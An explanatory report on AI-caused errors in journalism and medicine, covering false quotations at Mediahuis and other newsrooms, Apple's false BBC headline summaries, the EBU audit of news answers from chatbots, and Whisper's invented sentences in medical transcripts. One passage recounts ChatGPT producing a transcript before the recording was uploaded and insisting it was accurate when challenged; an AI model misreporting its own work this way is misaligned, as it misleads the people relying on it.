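### False quotations at Mediahuis

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and then ran the Irish division of its Belgian owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the group's "Journalism and Society" fellow and began writing a newsletter about the press. In March 2026 NRC reported that 15 of his 53 posts contained quotations that did not appear in the sources he cited. Seven of the people he quoted confirmed that they hadn't made the statements in those sources or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else, according to Democrat Online's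 *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026).

Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, was one of the people Peter Vandermeersch misquoted. His newsletter attributed to her the claim that "immersive understanding" was the next frontier of journalism. When NRC checked the line with her, she answered, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot" (Irish Times, *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote*, 2026).

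In *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch says he summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool, worked from the summaries, and should have presented the words as paraphrases. Bell rejects this explanation in *Did I Really Say That?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). She says Vandermeersch quoted eight people from an issue of the magazine in which none of them appeared, so there was nothing to paraphrase. Some of the quotations may therefore have been invented outright, while others were summaries presented as quotations.

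Vandermeersch must have known the danger, because he had repeatedly warned colleagues about this mistake. He also discovered some of the false quotations months before NRC did. He then used AI less, but left the errors uncorrected until NRC exposed them.

Mediahuis suspended him temporarily, and its newspapers took down articles based on the newsletter, including eight on the *Irish Independent*'s website. Mediahuis's guidelines already required journalists to verify information, quote people's actual words and correct mistakes promptly. In a statement printed in The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*, group chief executive Gert Ysebaert pointed to the company's "strict rules" and announced no new ones.

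The weakness was in the checking, and another rule against false quotations would have added little. The Irish editors who ran Vandermeersch's articles had reported to him as chief executive only months before, and they may have been slow to question his work. At the law firm Butler Snow, junior lawyers had likewise left a senior colleague's citations unchecked.

NRC's figure of 15 in 53, or 28%, is unusual because it has a denominator, as does an earlier case described by Tobitt. In January 2023, after readers learned of errors in one article, the technology site CNET audited all 77 articles it had produced with an in-house AI tool and corrected 41. Some corrections were for trivial slips such as incomplete company names. Neither figure gives a general error rate for journalists who use AI, since the first covers a single careless writer and the second a discontinued batch of financial explainers.

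### How newsrooms change their rules

Ars Technica and Mediahuis responded differently to similar failures. Other cases collected by Tobitt suggest why.

| Failure | Safeguard at the time | Announced response |
|---|---|---|
| *Chicago Sun-Times*, May 2025: a summer reading list with books that don't exist | None for this supplement, which an outside supplier provided and no editor reviewed | Outside content must meet the paper's standards and carry a label |
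| *Mississippi Free Press*, April 2026: an AI-written column by an invented author | No formal AI policy | A public AI policy and staff training |
| *Berlingske*, Denmark, May 2026: invented quotations and experts | AI may not write articles, and a journalist must process its output | Suspension of the journalist, removal of a section and two corrections |
| Mediahuis, March 2026: false quotations in 15 posts | Quotations must match the speaker's words | Suspension and removal of articles |
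| Ars Technica, February 2026: false quotations from a blog | No unlabelled AI-generated material | Dismissal and a ban on using AI to extract or summarise what sources say |

The two outlets that had no safeguard against the failure promised to introduce one. *Berlingske* and Mediahuis, whose rules already forbade what had happened, disciplined the journalist involved. Ars Technica disciplined its journalist and also promised a new safeguard, perhaps because its old rule covered the result but not the method. Five prominent cases can't establish a general pattern, and newsrooms may tighten their editing without announcing it.

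A failure at one newsroom can also change the rules at another. In July 2025 the *Wisconsin State Journal* ran a front-page story about a development plan for downtown Madison that contained errors and material from a source that AI had fabricated. The paper replaced the story and fired the reporter, Audrey Korte. Shreiner reports in *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* that Korte had used Microsoft's Copilot, which the paper's owner, Lee Enterprises, had installed on her work computer. Korte said she had received no training or written AI policy.

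*Isthmus*, another Madison news organisation, had broken the story of the fabrication. According to Shreiner, the incident prompted its editor, Judith Davidoff, to create an AI policy for her own staff. Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, led two sessions on how the staff did and didn't want to use AI, then began drafting the policy. The specific link between the incident and Davidoff's decision makes this better evidence of influence than a policy that merely follows a scandal. But her newsroom had investigated the failure and knew it far better than most people who read about it. *The Capital Times*, also in Madison, was still studying other organisations' policies when Shreiner wrote.

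Counting new policies would overstate how much practice has changed. States Newsroom, an American network of local news sites, released its AI policy in May 2026. One of its sites, Kansas Reflector, wrote in *Our pledge to the people of Kansas* (2026) that from one perspective the policy codified what the site already did, and that it had never run stories or columns created by AI. By contrast, Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes newsrooms where journalists use tools such as ChatGPT with no formal policy, often because nobody has the time or money to write one.

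News organisations disagree about what counts as a failure. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* attached a notice to a Harvard professor's column because he had broken the paper's code by using AI to condense it. Less than two weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, on the grounds that the opinion was his own. A journalist who hears about both cases learns that false quotations are unacceptable everywhere, but not whether it is acceptable to use AI.

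### What people do after an error

Vandermeersch kept using AI after it had misled him. In his apology, he said he used it for translation, working through documents, and trying out ideas, headlines and angles, "with far less naïve trust than before". Most of these tasks differ from the one that went wrong, but working through documents is close to it, since his false quotations came from summaries of reports. He also wrote the apology on the day of his suspension, when he had a strong reason to stress how careful he had become.

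If his description is accurate, surveys would miss the change. He would count as an AI user before and after the failure, even though he used and trusted AI less afterward. Someone who had avoided AI and decided not to try it because of his case would also give the same answer before and after.

People who hear about such an error disagree over what to blame. *ChatGPT lies then gaslights reporter with fake transcript*, a discussion on the gaming website EN World, concerns a reporter who asked ChatGPT for help with a podcast transcript. ChatGPT produced a transcript before he had uploaded the recording and, when he challenged it, insisted that the transcript was accurate. The reporter used the episode to warn others. Some people in the discussion took the episode as evidence about ChatGPT, while others blamed the reporter for choosing the wrong tool.

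One forum poster said that colleagues used ChatGPT and Copilot throughout the day but transcribed meetings with an AI feature built into Microsoft Teams. That person applied the lesson to only one product and one task. In the experiments on algorithmic transference, people generalised more broadly on average. A few forum posts can't show which reaction is typical, especially among journalists.

The Polish journalist Łukasz Koterba knows the Mediahuis case in detail and still uses AI. His Press.pl article about it, *Sztuczna, kusząca, niebezpieczna. Fascynacja AI pogrążyła byłego naczelnego dziennika w Holandii*, appeared on 5 December 2026, almost nine months after the suspension, and presents Vandermeersch as a warning to anyone fascinated by AI. Koterba begins by disclosing that he brainstormed with Claude and ChatGPT and asked them to help find documents and statements. He says he then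 checked everything at the source, transcribed his interviews himself and typed every sentence. Critics of AI scandals hope journalists will respond this way, but a journalist writing about false quotations is unusually likely to check his own quotations.

### Surveys of journalists

Medianet, Cision and Muck Rack, three companies that sell services to the public relations industry, regularly survey journalists about AI. *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* (Medianet, 2026) covers Australia. *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) presents Cision's international survey, and *Tool Of The Trade* (The Magazine Manager, 2026) summarises Muck Rack's.

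| Survey | Share using AI | Measure of worry | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medianet, 803 journalists in Australia | 37% in 2024, then 54% | Concerned about AI's effect on the quality of journalism: 88% in 2024, then 93% | January 2026 |
| Muck Rack | 77% in 2025, then 82% | Named unchecked AI use as a concern for journalism: 18% in 2025, then 26% | Dates not given |
| Cision, nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets | 67%, then 79% a year later | No comparable trend | Dates not given |

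Medianet's respondents answered before the Ars Technica and Mediahuis cases, so neither case can explain their use of AI or their concern about it. They could have been reacting to earlier failures, such as the invented reading list of May 2025, but concern had already risen from 79% in 2023 to 88% in 2024. Muck Rack and Cision both published their surveys in 2026, and without fieldwork dates it is unclear whether their respondents had heard of either case. Even in a survey taken entirely afterwards, any effect of the cases would be hard to separate from the existing rise in adoption.

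Medianet and Muck Rack asked different questions, so their figures of 93% and 26% don't contradict each other. Medianet's figure includes anyone concerned about AI's effect on journalism. Muck Rack's survey compared unchecked AI with other problems, and lack of funding and disinformation both ranked higher, at 32% each. A journalist could worry about AI and still consider lack of money a bigger threat.

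If Medianet's figures for respondents who used AI (54%) and those concerned about its effects (93%) both describe the full sample, at least 47% of respondents were in both groups. That means at least 87% of AI users were concerned, so the rise in use can't have come mainly from unconcerned people.

### Why use and worry rise together

The overlap makes it unlikely that journalists are indifferent to AI's effects, but they can worry about the profession and still be careless with their own drafts. Medianet asked about the integrity and quality of journalism as a whole, so some respondents may have been thinking of other people's errors, or of AI-written articles replacing reporting. Many also had reason to worry about their jobs, since 22% had lost work to AI or knew someone who had.

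Journalists appear somewhat cautious about which tasks they give to AI. In Cision's survey, the most common uses were brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%), research and fact-checking (43%), and transcribing or summarising interviews and audio (41%). Medianet's respondents most often used AI to summarise documents (50%) and transcribe (46%). Abramo finds it somewhat reassuring that the story itself "remains firmly in human hands".

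Invented quotations can enter a story even when journalists write the text themselves. Edwards said that he and Orland had written their story themselves, but the false words entered through his notes. Vandermeersch's entered through summaries. At *Berlingske*, the invented material came from a tool meant to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article, but nobody had given it the article. *The New York Times* printed an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, and took more than two weeks to correct it. All of these errors passed through a journalist who could have checked the source, unlike those made by AI assistants that summarise news for the public.

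A journalist who concludes from these scandals that AI shouldn't write articles could therefore keep doing what caused them. Lawyers can make a similar mistake if they remember that chatbots invent cases but forget that chatbots also misquote real ones. Using AI more carefully would mean checking every quotation against a recording or document, and none of the three surveys reports how often journalists do that.

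Pressure from employers would explain why people adopt a technology they distrust. Harrison Dupré writes that many media bosses are pushing staff to find uses for AI while clear guidelines are still lacking. Lee Enterprises put Copilot on Korte's computer but, she says, didn't train her to use it. Poynter reports that Chris Quinn, the editor of Cleveland's *Plain Dealer*, defended his paper's use of AI by saying "we don't have resources to do it any other way". In March 2026 the union at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, authorised what Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) calls the first American newsroom strike over AI protections.

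A company can punish one writer for trusting AI too much while it reorganises other work around AI. Five weeks before Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, it presented a trial in which AI agents would select, write and fact-check routine news before a person saw the result, according to Press Gazette's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out first line news* (2026).

But employers didn't force AI on everyone. Edwards described his use of it as an experiment, and Vandermeersch blamed his own enthusiasm. Many journalists probably use AI because it saves time on tedious work such as transcription. The evidence of pressure comes from individual newsrooms, and the surveys don't separate journalists who chose to use AI from those whose employers expected it.

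Pressure and convenience probably account for most of the rise in AI use. Worry may affect which tasks journalists hand over, though the surveys can't show that famous failures caused that worry. There is less reason to think the scandals have made checking routine. Van den Broeck (2026) reports in *Le Soir betrapt journalist op ongeoorloofd gebruik van AI* that the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* quietly parted with a journalist in November 2026 over unauthorised use of AI in "dozens" of articles, which it removed from its website. One newsroom's lapse is weak evidence about others, but this one came to light only after dozens of articles, in a country where the Mediahuis affair was national news.

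## A false BBC headline and an audit of AI news answers

No journalist checks the output of an AI system that summarises news directly for the public. In December 2024, an Apple system of this kind produced a false headline under the BBC's name, and Apple switched it off for news about a month later. In October 2025, a group of broadcasters published an error rate for four other systems, which stayed on the market. Both episodes concern what AI companies offer to audiences, so they are evidence about decisions to deploy AI more than about journalists' use of it.

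### Apple's notification summaries

In December 2024, Apple's software for summarizing iPhone alerts turned a BBC alert into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC's logo appeared beside the claim, so readers had good reason to think the BBC had reported it.

The feature also turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false headlines under the BBC logo. One declared Luke Littler the winner of a darts final that hadn't been played yet, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple was responding to several errors, though the case is often retold as one false headline.

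The BBC complained in December. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple didn't reply until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Critics thought this wasn't enough, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to remove the feature because "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice" (quoted in ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended*). By 16 January 2025 Apple had decided to suspend the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of iOS 18.3, and described them as "temporarily unavailable".

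Apple kept the summaries for other kinds of apps. Silicon Republic reports that Apple began putting them in italics to distinguish them from ordinary notifications, added a warning that the feature was unfinished and could make mistakes, and let users turn it off for individual apps from the lock screen.

News summaries returned later in 2025 with iOS 26, the next major version of the software. Users could choose whether to include news apps. Apple warned them that a summary might change a headline's meaning and told them to verify it, which left much of the checking to them. The suspension lasted less than a year, but the labels and the extra control for users remained.

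Nobody outside Apple knew how often the summaries were wrong, because the false alerts that people noticed and shared had no denominator.

### How the broadcasters graded AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test a known number of AI answers about the news, which made it possible to calculate an error rate. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the EBU's report on the test, covers the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, in 14 languages.

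Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked each assistant the same 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" One Finnish broadcaster ran the test in two languages, so there were 23 sets of answers, with up to 2,760 answers in total. Journalists graded 2,709 of these, along with 353 answers to questions of local interest that don't count towards the main results.

The 271 graders didn't know which assistant had written an answer. They checked each answer for inaccuracies, sourcing problems, failure to separate opinion from fact, opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster, and missing context, and rated each problem as absent, minor or significant. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Project staff then checked whether the evidence supported each rating of significant.

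Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Some errors were obvious. When asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

Reuters (2025) reported that assistants "misrepresent news content in nearly half their responses". This overstates what the grades showed, because an entirely true answer could still count towards the 45% with significant problems. The most common significant problems were with sourcing, a category that affected 31% of answers and included answers with no links at all. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20%.

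The breakdown by assistant shows how much the 45% depends on Gemini.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Context | Direct quotations, among answers containing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. Yet all four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini stood out because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page and 54% contained claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as attributing information to a broadcaster without linking to that broadcaster.

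The test itself may have encouraged the false attributions. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by crediting the broadcaster without using its material. Someone who asked the same question without the instruction might see fewer false attributions.

The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism and could lose audiences to the assistants. Hiding the assistants' names kept graders from favouring one of the four, but they could still have been too harsh on AI in general, and they had no answers written by people to compare. However, the organisers took the questions from real searches and chose topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, rather than trying to trip the assistants up.

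### Whether the rate has fallen

The audit repeated an earlier BBC test on a larger scale. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes that first test, in which 45 BBC journalists graded 362 answers to 100 news questions in December 2024 and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The EBU's 45% isn't directly comparable, because most of its answers came from other broadcasters and languages. The BBC's own share of the new test gives a fairer comparison, and there the rate fell to 37% of 237 answers.

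A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences between the two tests could have distorted it. The second test used free versions of the assistants, while the first used mostly paid ones, which probably hides some improvement. The second also had fewer questions about developing stories, which are harder for assistants to answer correctly, and this would exaggerate the improvement. Significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of this size.

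When the audit came out, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It seems not to have published another round by July 2026, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still uses the October 2025 figures. Without one, the audit can't show whether the broadcasters' rate has changed since mid-2025.

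Newer tests by other groups can't fill the gap because they measure different things. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories to six chatbots in February 2026. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Accuracy was 16% to 17% lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, and much lower when the question contained a false detail. On the questions with a false detail, GPT-5 was right 19% of the time and Grok 4 was right 70% of the time.

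The results also depend on the topic and on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a Forum AI study of four chatbots, nearly 36% of answers about elections had a factual error, but 90% failed when bias and the choice of sources also counted. Chatbots did better in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they mostly debunked falsehoods spread by other countries, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

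Given these figures, recent chatbots can almost certainly answer many simple news questions correctly, but the figures don't give a company or a reader one number to remember. Anyone who knew Mangione was alive could see without explanation that the headline about him was false, while checking a single answer in the broadcasters' audit could take a journalist several hours.

### What the companies did after the audit

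None of the four companies appears to have withdrawn its assistant or announced a change because of the audit. Reuters could report only their earlier, general positions. Google had welcomed feedback on Gemini, OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on hallucinations, and Perplexity advertised the accuracy of one of its research modes.

The assistants change all the time. By 16 October 2025, several days before the audit came out, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT with a version of GPT-5. An improvement after the audit could therefore be part of a company's normal schedule. It could also be a response to the audit, since the broadcasters published a checklist of errors for developers, who could have used it without telling anyone.

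InPublishing reports that the broadcasters began a campaign called Facts In: Facts Out, and that Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, complained that the AI industry was not making reliability a priority. In July 2026, nine months after the audit, the EBU was still asking for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news.

Audiences didn't turn away from chatbots either. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news, up from 7% in 2025. As with lawyers and journalists, we can't tell from this how many would have used them without the bad publicity, but the companies had no visible loss of users to worry about.

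### Why Apple gave way

The story-statistic gap in memory can't explain much of the difference, because a company doesn't have to rely on memory to know about an audit of its own product. The difference more likely depends on who complained, whom they could blame and how much the company would lose by giving in.

The false headline gave the BBC good reason to fear for its reputation. In a survey cited in the EBU's report, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. But the 22 broadcasters in the audit faced the same risk, since 15% of the answers that used their material misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies. A risk to reputation was therefore not enough to get a product changed. It may have mattered more that Apple's false headline had reached the BBC's readers, whereas the audit's answers went to staff running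 a test.

Responsibility was also clearer in Apple's case. Apple made the phone, the feature and, as Willison understood it, the small language model that wrote the summaries on the phone. The 45% figure covered assistants from four companies, so none had to answer for it alone. This explanation works less well for Google, because the audit also gave a separate rate for Gemini, twice the next-highest, and Google still announced no change.

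Apple could remove news summaries without removing anything else because its software already sorted apps into categories, and users still received the original headlines. A chatbot has no separate news feature to remove, since someone who asks about tariffs may want history, economics or this morning's news.

Even so, the other companies could have limited their answers about news without withdrawing their assistants. When the EBU considered testing the AI summaries in Google's search engine, it found that Google often showed none for current news. Answering fewer questions might have lowered the companies' error rates, but their chatbots became less likely to decline. NewsGuard found that the share of questions that chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, and in the broadcasters' audit they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

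A simpler explanation is that suspending news summaries for a few months cost Apple very little. The summaries were optional and worked only on its latest phones, and Apple makes its money from the phones. OpenAI and Perplexity, by contrast, are in the business of answering questions. If cost was the deciding factor, a poor error rate might have persuaded Apple just as well as a false headline did, and a false headline might have had no effect on ChatGPT.

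The sequence of events suggests that Apple didn't suspend the feature only because doing so was easy. It could have suspended the feature just as easily in December as in January, but it first offered only a clearer label and gave way after more criticism. Pressure evidently mattered, though it may have worked only because the feature was easy to give up. Separating the effects of pressure and ease would require a case of a famous error in a product that its maker depends on, or a high error rate in a feature that its maker could easily drop.

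Apple kept the same feature on for messages and alerts from other apps, although it presumably made some of the same errors there and would have been about as easy to suspend. A garbled message from a friend has no publisher to complain about it, so this favours the explanation based on a named victim. But such a message is also much less harmful than a false report of a suicide attempt sent to the public, so Apple may have judged that news needed more care.

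## Invented sentences in medical transcripts

A false sentence in a patient's record is much harder to notice than Apple's false headline, because often only the doctor and the patient know what they said to each other. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that hospitals were taking this risk with an AI scribe from the company Nabla. The software, built on Whisper, listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note.

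### How silence becomes text

Whisper has two parts. An encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers, and a decoder, which is a kind of language model, writes the transcript one short piece at a time. In the simplest setting, it picks whichever piece w has the highest probability

P(w | sound, text so far).

Clear speech leaves little doubt about the next word. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that silence and background noise carry almost no information about it, so the decoder relies almost entirely on the text so far and writes whatever usually comes next in transcripts. The correct transcript of silence is blank, which the decoder can produce only by ending the text at once, but OpenAI trained it to write fluent sentences.

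The text that Whisper invents often resembles its training data. For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on recordings without speech and collected more than 120,000 inventions. About a quarter were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching", which the researchers trace to the video transcripts OpenAI used in training.

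Barański and colleagues also added noise or other sounds to 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Whisper then produced detectable inventions in 0.3% of cases when they added one second of sound and in 44.5% when they added 30 seconds. A doctor who examines a patient without talking leaves a similar stretch without speech in the recording. In another test, software that removed such stretches before transcription reduced the rate from about 21% to 0.2%. The researchers could detect only repetitions and known stock phrases, so they would have missed a new sentence like the one about the boy with the umbrella.

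Weak evidence from the audio may not be enough to make a system invent a believable sentence. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed the last stage of the encoder in two other speech recognition systems, so that the audio no longer guided the text properly. The output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent invention.

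### What Careless Whisper measured

*Careless Whisper* used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people with aphasia and a control group. The 437 speakers talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures, and none of them was talking to a doctor about treatment.

Koenecke and colleagues ran the recordings through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs while correct text stayed the same, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and Whisper had produced more text than the person had spoken. They then checked these segments by hand. This method misses any invented text that appeared in both transcripts, so the true rate was probably higher than the 1.4% they reported.

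The researchers found 187 segments that had produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and classed 38% of these transcripts as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19% of the transcripts, invented names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and language such as a video presenter's sign-off or a made-up web address in 8%. The violent inventions are the easiest to retell, but a doctor would probably notice a killing in a patient's notes and is more likely to miss an invented health condition. One speaker described a wife making a doctor's appointment, and Whisper added a remark that somebody had "quite a handicap".

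Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Longer pauses probably explain part of the gap, since 41% of the audio from people with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Per hour of audio, the study's figures work out to about 4.0 affected segments for people with aphasia and 5.6 for the control group, because segments from people with aphasia were about twice as long. Per thousand words spoken, people with aphasia had the higher rate, at about 1.4 affected segments compared with 0.8. The rate per word is probably more relevant to patients, because it compares Whisper's inventions with how much they said.

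In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers ran the 187 segments again. Only 12 still produced inventions, nine of them from people with aphasia. The drop is too large to be due to chance, since 312 of the 374 transcripts from the spring had contained inventions. But rerunning only segments that had failed before can't show whether the update causes failures in others. The researchers also reran 250 segments from the whole collection and found one new invention, which is consistent with a rate of new failures between almost zero and about 2%.

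Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable invented text on the 187 segments. The researchers had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test favoured the other systems.

### Newer measurements

Whisper still invents text. In Zolkepli's tests, the large-v3 version wrote words for 62% of 42 clips that contained only background room noise. Zolkepli also searched collections of real recordings for obvious failures, meaning long repetitions or words where a detector found no speech.

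| Type of recording | Share of clips with an obvious failure |
|---|---|
| YouTube audio with heavy background noise | 54.7% |
| Spontaneous meetings, recorded from a distance | 2.9% |
| Conference calls | 0.4% |
| Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |
| Selected recordings of people reading aloud | 0.01% |

The same model can therefore seem almost perfect or almost useless, depending on the audio. A consultation recorded by a phone on the desk probably sounds more like a meeting than a parliamentary speech, but none of the collections contained medical recordings.

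Developers can make Whisper invent less text, but sometimes it then misses more real speech. A version retrained for Malay wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered only 41% of the short phrases in other clips, compared with 70% for the original. Zolkepli's own retrained version cut inventions on room noise to 2.4% and recovered 83% of the phrases, but it made more errors in many languages. In a clinic, a missing symptom could be as dangerous as an invented one, though it would be much less newsworthy.

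OpenAI reports that a transcription model it released in December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with noise and silence. OpenAI will shut down its hosted version of Whisper in February 2027, according to its *Speech to text*, and its *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) helps developers switch to its newer models. Anyone can still run the public version of Whisper, which users download about 4.6 million times a month by Zolkepli's count.

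Newer systems also struggle with severe speech impairments. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested systems on speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking. For mild cases, the average word error rate was 1.6% for Whisper and 0.9% for OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. For more severe cases, it reached 53% for Whisper and 60% for GPT-4o. These figures include every kind of error, so they don't measure how often either system invented sentences.

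A rate labelled "hallucination" may measure something other than invented sentences. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) counted an output as a hallucination if it had more word errors than there were spoken words. The highest rate, 27.9%, was mostly due to a model adding an introduction before its transcripts, and a different prompt cut the rate to 2.9%.

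### The Associated Press investigation

Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers for *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, published on 26 October 2024. Schellmann had also co-written *Careless Whisper*. Besides the umbrella story, they described a transcript in which Whisper had added that the people a speaker mentioned "were Black", and another in which it had made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". A photo caption in the version republished by the Pulitzer Center gives an example that would be more dangerous in a medical record, because a doctor could easily take the invented words for a symptom. A speaker said that a woman had got the telephone and a man had begun to pray, and Whisper wrote "I feel like I'm going to fall" several times.

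The article also reported much higher rates than the study. A University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected. An engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

These three people's figures can't be read as general error rates. They had different recordings and may have defined an invention differently, and reporters looking into a fault are more likely to hear from people who have run into it. Longer transcripts are also more likely to contain an invention. An hour-long meeting contains 360 ten-second segments, and if each had an independent 0.45% chance of containing an invention, about 80% of such meetings would have at least one. A model that invents text in eight out of ten meetings could therefore fail less often per segment than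 the one tested in *Careless Whisper*.

Burke and Schellmann reported the study's count of 187 inventions in more than 13,000 segments. They didn't mention that many of the speakers had aphasia or that most of the inventions had disappeared by December 2023. They also didn't document a case in which an invented sentence reached a patient's record. They pointed out that medical visits are confidential, which makes such cases hard to find.

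Readers got vivid examples and alarming figures in the same article, so nobody can tell which influenced them more. Separating the two effects, as Graeber and colleagues did with product reviews, would require telling some doctors only about the invented antibiotics and others only about the error rates.

Some of the detail was lost in retelling. The Associated Press had written that 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based tool that Nabla had adapted to medical language, but Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI’s transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said* reported that they used Whisper itself.

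### What happened to Nabla

Two days after the article appeared, Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own Whisper-based model on 7,000 hours of medical conversations, and that the raw transcript never went directly into a patient's record. Two days later, Nabla (2024) reported that its model's transcripts of the 187 segments from *Careless Whisper* contained no invented text.

That result is reassuring about those segments, but it is weak evidence about the product, because by December 2023 Whisper itself failed on only 12 of them. A different model may also fail on different recordings. In Zolkepli's test of clips on which one version of Whisper had got stuck repeating itself, another version got stuck on only 17%.

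Health-ISAC, an organisation through which healthcare providers share security information, also warned against assuming that Nabla's product had Whisper's faults. Its *Hacking Healthcare* (November 2024) explained that companies can retrain models like Whisper for their own purposes. The advice was sensible, but it didn't include an error rate for the retrained model that hospitals could use.

The company kept growing. Nabla (2025) and Nabla (2026) gave new figures when announcing an investment and a new chief executive.

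| Date and source | Clinicians | Organisations | Medical visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2024, Associated Press | Over 30,000 | 40 | 7 million in total |
| 28 October 2024, Nabla | Over 45,000 | Over 85 | 9 million in two years |
| June 2025, Nabla | Over 85,000 | Over 130 | 20 million a year |
| July 2026, Nabla | 100,000 | Over 190 | 40 million a year |

The number of clinicians more than tripled by July 2026 if one starts from the Associated Press figures, but slightly more than doubled if one starts from Nabla's own figure two days later. All the later numbers come from Nabla, which has an interest in looking popular, and the clinicians it counts in "supports 100,000 clinicians" may include people who rarely use the product. The figures still make a collapse in use very unlikely, but we can't tell from them how fast Nabla would have grown without the article, which may have put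 off some potential customers.

Individual hospitals' decisions are harder to trace. Burke and Schellmann had named Children's Hospital Los Angeles as a user, and Nabla still listed it in June 2025. The hospital therefore hadn't left for good, but it could have paused its use, renegotiated its contract or added checks without announcing it. Nabla (2026) announced in February that it would introduce the product throughout M Health Fairview, which has more than 10 hospitals and 60 clinics, after a multi-stage evaluation and a pilot. The evaluation could reflect worries raised by the article or a large buyer's ordinary caution.

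### Erased recordings

Nabla's chief technology officer told the Associated Press that the company erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla replied that clinicians could choose to store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. It did not say whether this option was new. Nabla now advertises on its website that each organisation can set its own data retention policy, but does not mention audio specifically.

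Without a recording, the remaining checks are weaker. Nabla's software splits each draft note into separate facts and uses a language model to compare them with the transcript and other patient information. This can catch a fact the software added when writing the note, but it may confirm an invented sentence that is already in the transcript. Software is also bad at spotting inventions from the text alone. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) found that detection became much less reliable without a correct transcript for comparison.

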